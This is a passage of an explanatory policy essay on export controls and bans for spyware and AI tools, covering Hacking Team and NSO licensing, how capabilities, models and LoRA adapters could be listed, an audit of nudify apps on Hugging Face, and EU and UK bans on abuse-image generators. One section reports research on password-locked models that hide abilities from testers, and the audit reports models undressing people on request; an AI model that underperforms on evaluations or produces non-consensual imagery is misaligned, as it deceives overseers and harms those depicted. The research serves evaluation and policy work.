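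### Hacking Team: one licence for 46 countries

The Italian company Hacking Team sold a similar product, Remote Control System. On 3 April 2015 the Italian economic ministry gave the company a global licence for 46 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, according to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked*. The company could sell in any of them without asking permission again.

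The ministry had plenty of warning. Human Rights Watch had published evidence in 2014 that Ethiopia used the company's spyware against journalists and opposition members abroad. Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* says that the group wrote to Italian officials in March 2014, citing evidence of use in Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, and asked them to impose a catch-all control. Officials therefore approved the sales even though they had information about the users and a rule that let them refuse.

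Italy revoked Hacking Team's global licence in 2016. Privacy International noted that Italy's relations with Egypt had worsened after Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate student, was tortured and killed there, though this does not prove his death caused the decision. The company's spokesman said in Dark Reading's *Hacking Team’s License To Sell Spyware Outside Europe Revoked* that it could still sell inside the EU and expected to receive individual licences for other countries. Officials would now have to review each buyer outside the EU, as they could have done from the start.

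### Should some spyware be on a banned list?

These failures suggest that checking buyers may not be enough. Amnesty International argued in 2023, after an investigation into the spyware Predator, that governments should permanently ban what it calls highly invasive spyware. Amnesty uses the term for spyware that gives its operator unlimited access to a device by default, if its functions cannot be limited or its use cannot be independently audited. It puts Predator and Pegasus in this group. It wants the sale and use of other spyware halted until governments have adequate safeguards.

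The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A state may interfere with someone's privacy only if the law allows it and the interference is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.
2. Highly invasive spyware opens everything on a phone to the operator, including the private messages of people who are not suspects.
3. The operator cannot restrict the spyware to the information that a particular investigation needs.
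4. No independent body can check afterwards what the operator looked at or copied.
5. A state therefore cannot show that any use of such spyware is proportionate.
6. If no use can be lawful, governments should ban the product for every buyer.

To support this ban, Amnesty needs the normative reading of "inherently abusive", on which every use is a violation whatever else it achieves. The functional reading would not be enough, since police can use Pegasus to investigate a murder. The normative claim is harder to establish for spyware than for thumbcuffs, because international law forbids torture in all circumstances but allows states to restrict privacy for good reasons, as Amnesty concedes in the first premise. The conclusion therefore depends on the claims about how the spyware works.

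The second premise is well supported for products such as Pegasus, which can read messages, switch on the microphone and follow the phone's location. But total access is not always disproportionate. If a kidnapper has hidden a child and won't say where, a judge might reasonably allow police to read everything on the kidnapper's phone for two days. A house search also exposes private papers and belongings unrelated to the crime.

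The third premise describes how companies currently build these products, which they can change. German newspapers reported in 2021 that the federal criminal police had bought a version of Pegasus with some functions disabled, because the full version would have broken German law. If those limits worked, that version might not count as highly invasive. A ban could then encourage companies to build narrower tools, which would be a good result, or to disable functions in a way that customers can quietly reverse.

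This makes the fourth premise the most important. In a house search, the owner usually knows that police came and can challenge what they took. Spyware is hidden from its target, and the company and its customer control the records. If a court cannot check those records, it cannot tell the two-day search for the child from two years of reading a rival politician's messages. A use that nobody can verify may still be proportionate, but a state that interferes with a right has to justify doing so, and under this premise it never could. The argument for a ban is therefore strong against spyware that cannot be audited, but it fails if an independent body can inspect the records and nobody can alter them.

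An official writing a banned list would have trouble turning this into an entry. Customs officers can see the spikes on a baton, but to find out whether a spyware product allows independent audits, someone would need access to its code and the servers that run it, and would have to check again after each update.

### The governments' answer

Governments that use spyware say they need it because suspects encrypt their messages. Police cannot read an encrypted message they intercept on the network, so they read it on the phone before the phone encrypts it. eco's *Ruling on State Trojans* (2025), a statement by a German internet industry association, calls this technique interception at the source. The Council of the European Union accepts that cyber-surveillance items may include legitimate tools for investigating crime and terrorism.

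Germany's Constitutional Court accepted part of this claim in August 2025, when it held that the country's laws on police spyware were partly unconstitutional. The industry association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the court's insistence that police may use spyware only for the most serious crimes. The ruling suggests that some uses of spyware can be lawful. But it concerns police who answer to independent courts, and German law requires software for interception at the source to be technically limited to communications from the date of the order onwards. The ruling does not support the use of spyware by a government whose judges approve every request, or whose tools lack such limits.

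European institutions have not agreed on a ban. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggested in 2022 that banning spyware as powerful as Pegasus would be the most effective protection. In June 2023, after an inquiry into spyware scandals in several member states, the European Parliament instead recommended strict conditions for using spyware.

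The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in London in February 2024, takes a middle course. It brings together governments, companies and campaigners to discuss the market for commercial hacking tools. Its founding declaration accepts that these tools can have legitimate uses and sets out four principles for them: accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. Precision addresses the third premise of Amnesty's argument, because a precise tool collects only what an investigation needs, while oversight and transparency address the fourth.

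In April 2025 more than twenty states backed a code of practice based on these principles. It covers how governments use the tools, control exports and choose suppliers. The code is voluntary, and Israel, where several leading spyware companies began, did not join. It relies on governments to supervise themselves, and the Polish decision on Rwanda shows that a government's assurance that it has checked for risks may be worth little. The code may have the most effect through purchasing, because spyware companies depend on state customers and would have to build auditable products if enough of those customers refused to buy anything else.

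### Blacklisting the seller

A government can also act against the company that makes spyware, without deciding which spyware is abusive. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that the department considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send them goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, which the department usually refuses.

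In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added two Israeli companies, Candiru and NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, to its Entity List. It said they had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and officials. In July 2023 it added Intellexa and Cytrox, the companies behind Predator. The listings restrict the companies' purchases of computers, software and other products from American suppliers. They do not prohibit the companies from selling spyware to a police force in Africa or Asia, or control how that force uses it.

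This approach has practical advantages over listing products. Officials don't need a technical definition, and a company can't escape by renaming its software or adding a feature. Officials do have to track owners and affiliates, because a company can escape by changing its own name or moving staff to a new company. The listing also deters lenders and partners. In 2022 the American defence company L3Harris dropped talks about buying NSO's technology after the White House objected.

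A blacklist can also reward a change of behaviour. The Commerce Department listed Sandvine, a Canadian network company, in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for mass web monitoring and censorship. It removed the company that October, after Sandvine promised to leave dozens of countries that Sandvine did not consider democratic. Officials have a lot of discretion in these decisions, and politics can influence them as easily as a company's conduct can. An American investment group bought control of NSO in 2025. In January 2026 NSO was still on the list and trying to get off it, and Candiru, Intellexa and Cytrox were still listed too. A few weeks earlier, the US Treasury had removed three people linked to Intellexa from its separate, harsher sanctions list.

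Other countries do not have to follow an American listing. Human Rights Watch reports that Circles, a surveillance company affiliated with NSO, is registered to export from Bulgaria until 2028. There is no evidence that its products went to Azerbaijan, but if it applies to sell there, the Bulgarian authorities will decide whether to allow it.

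## What exactly would be listed: a capability, a model, a fine-tune or a tool

A government can blacklist a spyware company without defining its product, but a list of banned or licensed AI items needs a definition so that developers, officials and courts know what it covers. The drafters could describe a capability, such as undressing a person in a photograph, or name a thing, such as a file of weights or an app. Things are much easier to list, although people mostly worry about capabilities.

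### Why a capability is hard to list

An inspector can tell whether a baton has spikes by looking at it. A capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, meaning a fact about what something would do under certain conditions. Nobody can yet reliably determine a model's capabilities from its weights, so testers have to give it tasks and look at the results. The results depend on the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use, such as a search engine, and any further training.

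*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, even one nobody has tried. A prompt that supplies the ability itself doesn't count, so a model that can translate French words only when the prompt contains a French dictionary does not possess the ability to translate them.

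A tester can prove that a model has a capability by finding one reasonable prompt that reliably works, but proving that the model lacks it would mean ruling out every reasonable prompt. If testers fail to elicit the capability, that is still evidence that the model lacks it, and the harder they tried, the stronger the evidence. But a developer could honestly certify that a model cannot do something, and a user could find a way a month later.

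Greenblatt and colleagues also built language models with hidden abilities, training them to do well on tasks such as coding and maths when the prompt contained a password, and badly when it did not. A tester without the password would have underestimated the models. Further training on a few good worked examples often brought the hidden ability back, but poor examples worked less well. The scores of ordinary models also depend heavily on the tester. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which changing the test set-up made much more difference on some tasks than changing the version of the model.

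A good score can also be misleading. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on a public four-option quiz on biology related to biological weapons, compared with about 25 per cent for blind guessing. A model could therefore do fairly well on the quiz while knowing little biology.

A list entry for a capability would have to specify which prompts, tools and further training count in deciding whether a model has it. If only plain prompts count, a developer can keep a model off the list by training it to refuse. If unlimited further training counts, nearly every large model belongs on the list, because somebody with enough data and computing power could teach it the task. A workable entry would need a limit between the two, such as a maximum cost of further training.

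The same problem arises in deciding who is responsible. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes a model more reliable at something already within its reach from training that extends its reach. A law could hold the original developer responsible for abilities already within the model's reach, and whoever did the further training responsible for new ones. But under the paper's definition, what is within reach depends on how much sampling and training the tester allows, so an official would still have to set a numerical limit.

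### Seven things that an entry could name

The alternative is to list one of the objects that developers make and pass on.

| Object | Usual maker | How it crosses a border | Evidence of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | University and company researchers | In published papers and code | Almost none |
| Data set | Companies, public bodies, volunteers, labelling contractors | By download or private transfer | What the makers selected and how they labelled it |
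| General model | Mostly large companies and well-funded research groups | By download if the weights are open; if they are closed, it usually stays on the company's servers | Documentation and choice of training data |
| Fine-tune | Companies, researchers, hobbyists | By download or private transfer | Training examples, name, description |
| Adapter, a small add-on file | The same people, often working at home | By download or private transfer, in a much smaller file | The same, plus the model it fits |
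| Finished system | Software companies, individual developers | By download, or inside equipment | Interface, instructions, safeguards, advertising |
| Online service | A provider with its own or rented computers | Requests and answers cross, but the model need not | The same as for a system, plus records of use |

Customs officers can subtract each shipment of leg cuffs from the quantity on a licence, but this does not work for a file, which the recipient can copy. According to SIPRI, AI algorithms, data and models almost always move electronically, so export authorities have to rely on methods such as audits with digital forensics. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

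### How purpose builds up during development

In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann suggests that exporters look for signs of purpose at each stage of development. For software, they can apply the "specially designed" test. Technology falls under a control only if it is "required" for the performance or functions that put the item on the list.

Suppose a list includes a drone that finds armoured vehicles by itself. The learning algorithm is not "required" in this sense, because engineers use the same algorithm to sort fruit. Raw aerial video probably isn't either. But if people have outlined every armoured vehicle in the video and labelled it by type, there is clear evidence that the data set is meant for the drone. The evidence is stronger for a model trained on those labels, and a program that connects the model to the drone's controls would be hard to explain in any other way.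 Brockmann adds that many arms producers label their own data or commission a data set for the purpose, which makes the classification easier.

The staged approach works less well for products with many uses. A company may design a model to sell off the shelf to a wide range of customers, and a buyer may put it into a weapon or a surveillance system. No stage of development would show that purpose because the developer did not have it. Brockmann accepts that export controls cannot cover every widely applicable model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. The staged approach also depends on records that the exporter holds, such as instructions to the people who labelled the data. An official who has only the finished weights can see very little of this history.

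Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that export controls on AI should concentrate on data, because an AI system is distinctive for what it has learned from data. Researchers developed deep neural networks between the 1960s and the 1980s, and ordinary computing uses the same kinds of hardware and software as AI. The paper suggests restricting data that supports military surveillance and targeting, some of which American law may already control.

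Listing makes sense for a set of labelled military images, which has a known maker and few civilian uses, but it is much harder to apply to general models. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that these models learn from personal information gathered across the web, which can help an army track people even though nobody collected it for that purpose. They conclude that developers may have to keep personal data out of commercial models altogether. That would be a rule about how companies train models, which an export list could not impose.

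### A narrow entry and the general model outside it

American regulators have already tried to list one kind of AI software by its technical features. According to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, a rule of 2020 restricted exports of software for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures, if it does all of the following:

- gives the user a graphical interface for identifying objects in the imagery
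- evens out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the example pictures of the object
- trains a particular type of neural network to detect the object, using pictures with and without it
- identifies the object in new imagery by matching its rotational pattern

An exporter can check a product against these features in an afternoon. But the entry does not cover programs without a graphical interface, even if they are good at finding missile launchers. It does not cover general models either. Henderson and colleagues cite a demonstration in which someone adapted CLIP, a general image model, to analyse satellite imagery using only open-source software.

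If regulators had instead listed any software that can find objects in satellite pictures, the entry would have covered CLIP and every similar model, and affected the farmers and mapmakers who use them. Brockmann suggests adding entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition, with technical parameters for the software. Drafting those entries would involve the same choice between an entry that is easy to avoid and one that covers general models.

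Regulators might try to exempt general models that have good safeguards. This could work for a closed model, because the company controls the only copy. It would work much less well for open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that risks spread irreversibly once a developer releases the weights, and that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

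Safeguards on open models are improving. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI deliberately trained its open gpt-oss models for harmful tasks and reported that they still did not reach its thresholds for high capability. According to the report, it is also hard to evaluate how well such safeguards would withstand real attackers. An exemption would therefore depend on testing for the absence of a capability, and tests of that kind give the weakest evidence.

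### The arithmetic of an adapter

People who specialise a general model often leave its weights unchanged and train a small adapter that works only with the original model. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

Most of a model's weights form large rectangular grids of numbers, called matrices. Take one such matrix, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It contains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. With LoRA, the developer freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted model uses their product as a correction:

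W′ = W + BA

At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8 per cent of the original 16.8 million. The product BA is 4,096 by 4,096, so it can alter every number in W, but only in patterns that 16 columns can produce. That is enough for many narrow tasks. For a square matrix of width *d*, an adapter of rank *r* has 2*r*/*d* times as many numbers as the matrix, so a lower rank means a smaller file.

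A large model has many matrices. If each contained 16.8 million numbers, an adapter for 128 of them would contain 16.8 million numbers in total, the same as one original matrix. At two bytes per number, the adapter would take up about 34 megabytes, while a model with 7 billion weights would take up about 14 gigabytes.

This separation is attractive for control because a government could leave the general model alone and list only the adapter, which contains whatever the maker added for a particular purpose. A law could treat spikes that clip onto any baton in the same way. The difference is that an adapter is cheap to make, and anyone who has the general model can train another. Stopping one file at a border achieves little if its maker or someone else can replace it the same day.

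An adapter also does nothing without a general model. To find out what it does, an official needs the right model, and the result depends partly on what that model could already do. The same adapter file, trained on one woman's face, may produce harmless portraits with one image model and sexual images with another.

A user can also add BA to W permanently and pass on the result as a normal full-size model. The EU's anti-torture rule on components inside unlisted products would cover the merged model only if the adapter were removable and were the model's "principal element". Removal is feasible, because someone with the original weights could subtract them from the merged ones and largely recover the adapter's effect. The drafters were writing for goods such as batons and did not have to consider whether 0.8 per cent of the numbers can be the "principal element".

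Inspectors may eventually learn more from a model's weights. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes ways to tell whether someone fine-tuned an image model on inappropriate pictures without making the model produce any. The methods include examining the weights. The paper recommends controlled experiments to test the methods in combination, so officials could not yet rely on them.

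### What the Oxford researchers could tell from a name

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) provides the best available evidence on who makes adapters and why. The three researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted downloadable models for making realistic images of identifiable people. They first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439, with almost 15 million downloads in total, and 80 per cent carried the LoRA tag. Some makers had used as few as 20 pictures of a person, and according to an online tutorial, the training could take 15 minutes on a home computer.

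A licensing authority would find these makers hard to deal with, because the models came from 2,804 accounts and about half of those had uploaded only one. But one account had uploaded 975, so a site could remove a noticeable share of the models by closing a few accounts. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers searched the tags for signs of sexual purpose and found "sexy" on 14.5 per cent of the models, but "nude" on only 77 and "nsfw" (not safe for work) on 46. They then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. They classed about 2,080 as deepfake models, of which 96 per cent depicted women. Only 257 of these also counted as sexual, mostly because the woman depicted had appeared in adult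 films.

The low number may reflect Civitai's rules more than the makers' intentions. At the time, the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people but did not clearly prohibit models of them. A maker could comply by choosing modest sample pictures, and the researchers suspect that many did. An official who judged adapters by their descriptions would have the same problem, because makers would change them.

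The study does not show how people used the models they downloaded. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, and some users may have wanted only ordinary portraits. But the researchers found no sign that the people depicted had consented. They counted only public models, so the total leaves out any exchanged privately.

Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai later banned models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is far fewer than the Oxford researchers had counted, so the ban probably made these models harder to find. However, nobody has counted the copies on other sites or on people's own computers.

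### Apps and services: the audit of Hugging Face

A finished app gives an official more to examine than a file of weights does. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, covers the apps on Hugging Face. Hugging Face stores models and also hosts about 1.5 million small apps, called Spaces, that let visitors run a model in a web browser.

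On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each. They then used a language model to review the source code of those that produce images or video, which numbered nearly 500 according to a letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Only 3 per cent showed signs of checking the images they produced, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. Because this review could miss safeguards built into the underlying models, the researchers also tested nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces. They asked each, in plain words, to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so.

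To find out what visitors want, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, and 73 per cent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7 per cent, or about 50, targeted a child. The non-sexual requests were for ordinary editing, such as restoring an old photograph.

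The researchers are too confident in calling the 73 per cent a lower bound on the grounds that they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. They counted requests rather than people, and someone who gets an error message may try again in different words. A model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its decisions by hand. They acknowledge that they could not tell how many of the people pictured were real. Even if the true share were half as large, it would be a serious problem for an app that presents itself as a general image editor.

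The audit also shows what evidence is available for a system. An official can check whether the code includes a filter and whether the app's name or tags advertise undressing. If the app runs as a service, the provider may also have records of users' requests. These records are the best evidence of use available for any of the seven objects, but collecting them means reading private requests.

An August update to the web version of AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce such images. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. A host that wants to remove offending apps needs only positive results like these. The prototype would be much less useful for certifying that an app is safe, since another prompt might produce the images even if the test's prompts did not.

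Removing an app leaves the model in place, as The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* points out, and another developer can quickly build a new app around it. The article also gives the usual defence of Hugging Face, that a site for sharing models neither builds these tools nor sells them for this purpose, and that the same complaint would apply to any cloud company. This defence is reasonable for stored weights but weaker for Spaces, because Hugging Face runs them on its own infrastructure and could switch one off for everyone.

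### Can developers leave a capability out?

A list could treat general models differently if some of them lacked a dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether developers can produce such models by filtering the training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the data. For another, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. For a third, they used a gentler filter late in training, with a second program checking the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

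The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. They did no better than chance on questions about the filtered biology that did not show the possible answers together. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, but the models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

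The authors admit that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect getting good data to be harder. The biology quiz's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their data sets and tests, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Filtering therefore makes the capability more expensive to add than a refusal does, but it doesn't prove that the capability is absent.

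*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives some reason to think the method would work on larger models. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. It scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology. The effect grew with model size, but even the largest model was tiny by current standards. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but the experiment also shows a drawback of the method, because the filtered model would be of little use to a doctor.

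Henderson and colleagues tried to block a particular fine-tune instead. In a small experiment, they trained a language model to be hard to adapt for identifying people's gender but still adaptable for classifying their professions. This largely worked, but the task was much simpler than those that worry governments.

A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave their own models each question with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. Connecting a search engine to a model that lacks the knowledge can therefore create a system that has it. Additional safeguards helped, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien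 and colleagues note that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without the model, so the model may add little danger in these cases.

The method also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with earlier attempts to filter out abusive text, which did not consistently make models safer. They suspect that a model can learn precise scientific facts only from a small set of documents, but can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with harmful requests, from almost anywhere. They studied only text, so their results provide little evidence about image models that undress people in photos.

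For scientific knowledge, however, filtering could create something easier to license than a capability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory could apply for access, and an official or the company could verify its identity. Users of the general model would need no such check, as long as access to the database stayed restricted to trusted users.

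## AI tools banned outright: generators of child abuse images and non-consensual nudes

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned the sale in the EU of AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse images or realistic nudes of real people without their consent. The ban also covers some general image generators whose makers did not intend them to produce such images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the Act, which already prohibited eight other practices.

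Members of the European Parliament introduced the ban by attaching it to a bill meant to simplify the AI Act. A scandal over the chatbot Grok prompted them to act. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how Grok gained picture-editing features in late December 2025, after which users flooded the social network X with sexualised fakes of women and girls. Until then, EU law had dealt with such fakes mainly through rules on privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the bill through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that legislators saw a gap in the law and a chance to fill it.

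Parliament voted for the final text on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The ban took effect about eleven months after the scandal, while the EU took more than six years to move gang chains from its licensed list to its banned one. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong procedure, because the AI Act already provides for regular reviews of Article 5. A slower review might have settled some of the questions the text leaves open.

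### When selling a system breaks the law

The regulation sets the same conditions for child abuse material and for adult images made without consent. A provider breaks the law in either of two cases.

The first is that the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider whose website advertises "undress anyone" has stated that purpose, and an official can show it with little more than a screenshot.

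The second case covers systems with some other purpose. It applies only if all of the following are true:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
- A user can get that result without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the result and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

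"Reproducible" means that one freak picture is not enough, so an official has to get the same kind of result several times.

The condition on technical modification limits how much further training counts, a question that any list of capabilities raises. The EU set the limit in words rather than as a number. If someone spent 15 minutes training an adapter on one person's photographs, and a general image model then produced nudes of that person, the model's developer would say that the training was a significant technical modification. A regulator could answer that nothing a hobbyist finishes in 15 minutes is significant. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so its interpretation is not yet final.

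Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and pictures, and giving people a way to report abuse. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This standard is easier to meet than Article 5, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article, but a recital cannot override it, so a provider whose filter fails one time in fifty would be unwise to rely on the softer wording.

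The safeguards must also withstand tricks that a provider can reasonably foresee. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that companies such as OpenAI and Google block requests for sexual pictures of real people, but users can get round them. Whether those products comply depends on how easily and how often users get round the blocks. The standard will rise as safeguards improve, so a system that was lawful in December 2026 could become unlawful without changing.

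For general image generators, the EU has in effect written a safety requirement that carries the penalties of a ban. The banned list for torture equipment has nothing similar. A maker of thumbcuffs cannot get them off Annex II by vetting customers or fitting a better lock.

### Why the capability stays lawful

According to recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images. A company may train a model that could draw a realistic nude of a real person, and may sell a product built on it if the product has another purpose and adequate safeguards. Legislators had a practical reason to allow this, because a model that learns human anatomy for medical illustration or life drawing can probably also draw a nude with a face taken from a photograph.

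AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had argued for something similar in April. The group, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, wanted the ban to cover only systems that make sexualised fakes easier to produce and whose providers neither install adequate safeguards nor act on misuse. It proposed judging a system by its functions, possible applications, objectives and training data. Most of these factors appear in some form in the final text.

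The rule for users is even narrower. A deployer, the AI Act's term for a person or organisation that uses a system, breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A travel agency that retouches beach photographs with a badly protected editor does not breach Article 5, even if the editor once produces a nude by accident. An employee who gets round a good filter to make a nude image of a customer without consent does breach it, although the system's provider may not have.

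The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. The ban on use therefore doesn't cover a schoolboy who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph at home, and he can be held liable only under other laws, such as national criminal law. The ban affects him mainly by limiting which tools he can find on sale.

### Consent, medicine and realism

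The rules on adult images depend on consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. The consent must also cover the particular generation or alteration. A model's agreement to a nude photo shoot does not cover an AI video based on the photographs.

Recital 12 adds that a system intended for this kind of material should have a way to collect and demonstrate consent from the person depicted. The sentence is awkward, because a system intended for images made without consent is illegal whatever records it keeps. It makes most sense as a rule for systems intended to make realistic nudes of real people who agree. Such a system might require the person in the photograph to confirm the request live on camera, since a box ticked by the uploader would not prove that person's consent.

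The regulation also limits which pictures count:

| Picture | Does the ban on adult images cover it? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude made from a colleague's holiday photograph without her consent | Yes |
| The same colleague in a bikini, with no intimate parts showing | No |
| A nude of an invented adult | No |
| A cartoonish nude of a politician | No |
| A realistic nude of a politician standing on the moon, without consent | Yes, because the person must look real but the setting need not |
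| An existing nude photograph with a new background | No |
| An existing photograph edited to expose more of the body, without consent | Yes |
| A simulated result of breast surgery, with the patient's explicit consent | No |
| An image of an unconscious patient's body, which doctors need for emergency treatment | No |

The medical exception for patients who cannot consent applies only when medical professionals use the system for diagnosis or treatment, and they must still follow medical and data protection law. Virtual fitting rooms need no exception if they leave intimate parts covered.

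The entry on bikinis is the most disputable in the table. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, and Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that helps victims of online abuse, counts tools that strip people to their underwear as nudifiers. Someone who finds such a picture of herself may feel as violated as she would by a nude one. But a ban on realistic pictures of people in swimwear would have affected clothes shops, and legislators chose a limit that an official can check by looking at the picture.

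An official can't tell from a picture, or from the program that made it, whether the person depicted consented. Export rules on hacking tools had the same difficulty, because a tool doesn't show whether the system's owner has given permission. The official has to look at how the service deals with the people depicted, which a copy of the software may not reveal.

Consent cannot make child abuse material lawful. The only exception is for people who have a defence under national law for acting "without right", the term in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. The regulation's examples are authorities investigating crime and people testing whether a system complies with the ban. An AI system built to produce such material is the nearest equivalent in AI to a spiked baton, since it has no lawful use outside investigation and testing. A nudifier is different because two adults could use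 one to make pictures of themselves, which is a practical use and harms nobody. The EU therefore had to base its ban on the lack of consent instead of on what the tool does.

### The British offences

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making or adapting a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or for "facilitating" their creation. It also criminalises possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for either purpose. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

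A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", so the drafters did not have to decide which object to list. The definition covers both a 30-megabyte adapter and a complete website, and probably also a file of prompts written to get such images from an ordinary model. The word "adapt" covers fine-tuning. The same Act extends an older offence of possessing a manual on child abuse to include guidance on creating the images, which matters because anyone with a good tutorial can replace a deleted adapter.

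The test is what someone made or adapted the tool for. A general image model doesn't meet it merely because criminals can misuse it. The EU's ban also covers missing safeguards, but the British offence does not, so a careless company that sells an unfiltered image generator commits no offence under this section as long as it did not make the generator for abuse images. The test resembles the Budapest Convention's rule on hacking tools, except that the British text does not say "primarily".

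Once prosecutors have shown that a tool is a generator, the accused must prove most of the defences. A person charged with possession or supply has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the tool was. Someone who received a generator without asking for it must prove that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Defences also cover police work, the intelligence services and the online safety functions of Ofcom, the communications regulator. A company that stores a user's file is not guilty if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out.

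Nudification tools come under a separate offence. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* summarises it as making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a tool or service that can generate "purported intimate images" of a person. The summary does not mention possession, which is part of the child abuse offence. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) says the test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the tool or service is made or supplied to generate such images. Hanson and Levitt, both ministers, drafted the clause after Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment.

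Under this test, prosecutors do not have to prove what a maker privately intended. A site that calls itself an "AI photo studio" but sells a menu of sexual poses would fail it, whatever its terms of service say. The test's weakness is that a court may consider all the circumstances, so developers of ordinary editors cannot be certain whether their tools would pass. If nearly three quarters of the requests to a general picture editor are sexual, as in the audit of Hugging Face, a reasonable person would probably not say on the first day that its owner supplies it for undressing people. After a year of such reports and no new filter, that person might.

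### Testing without committing a crime

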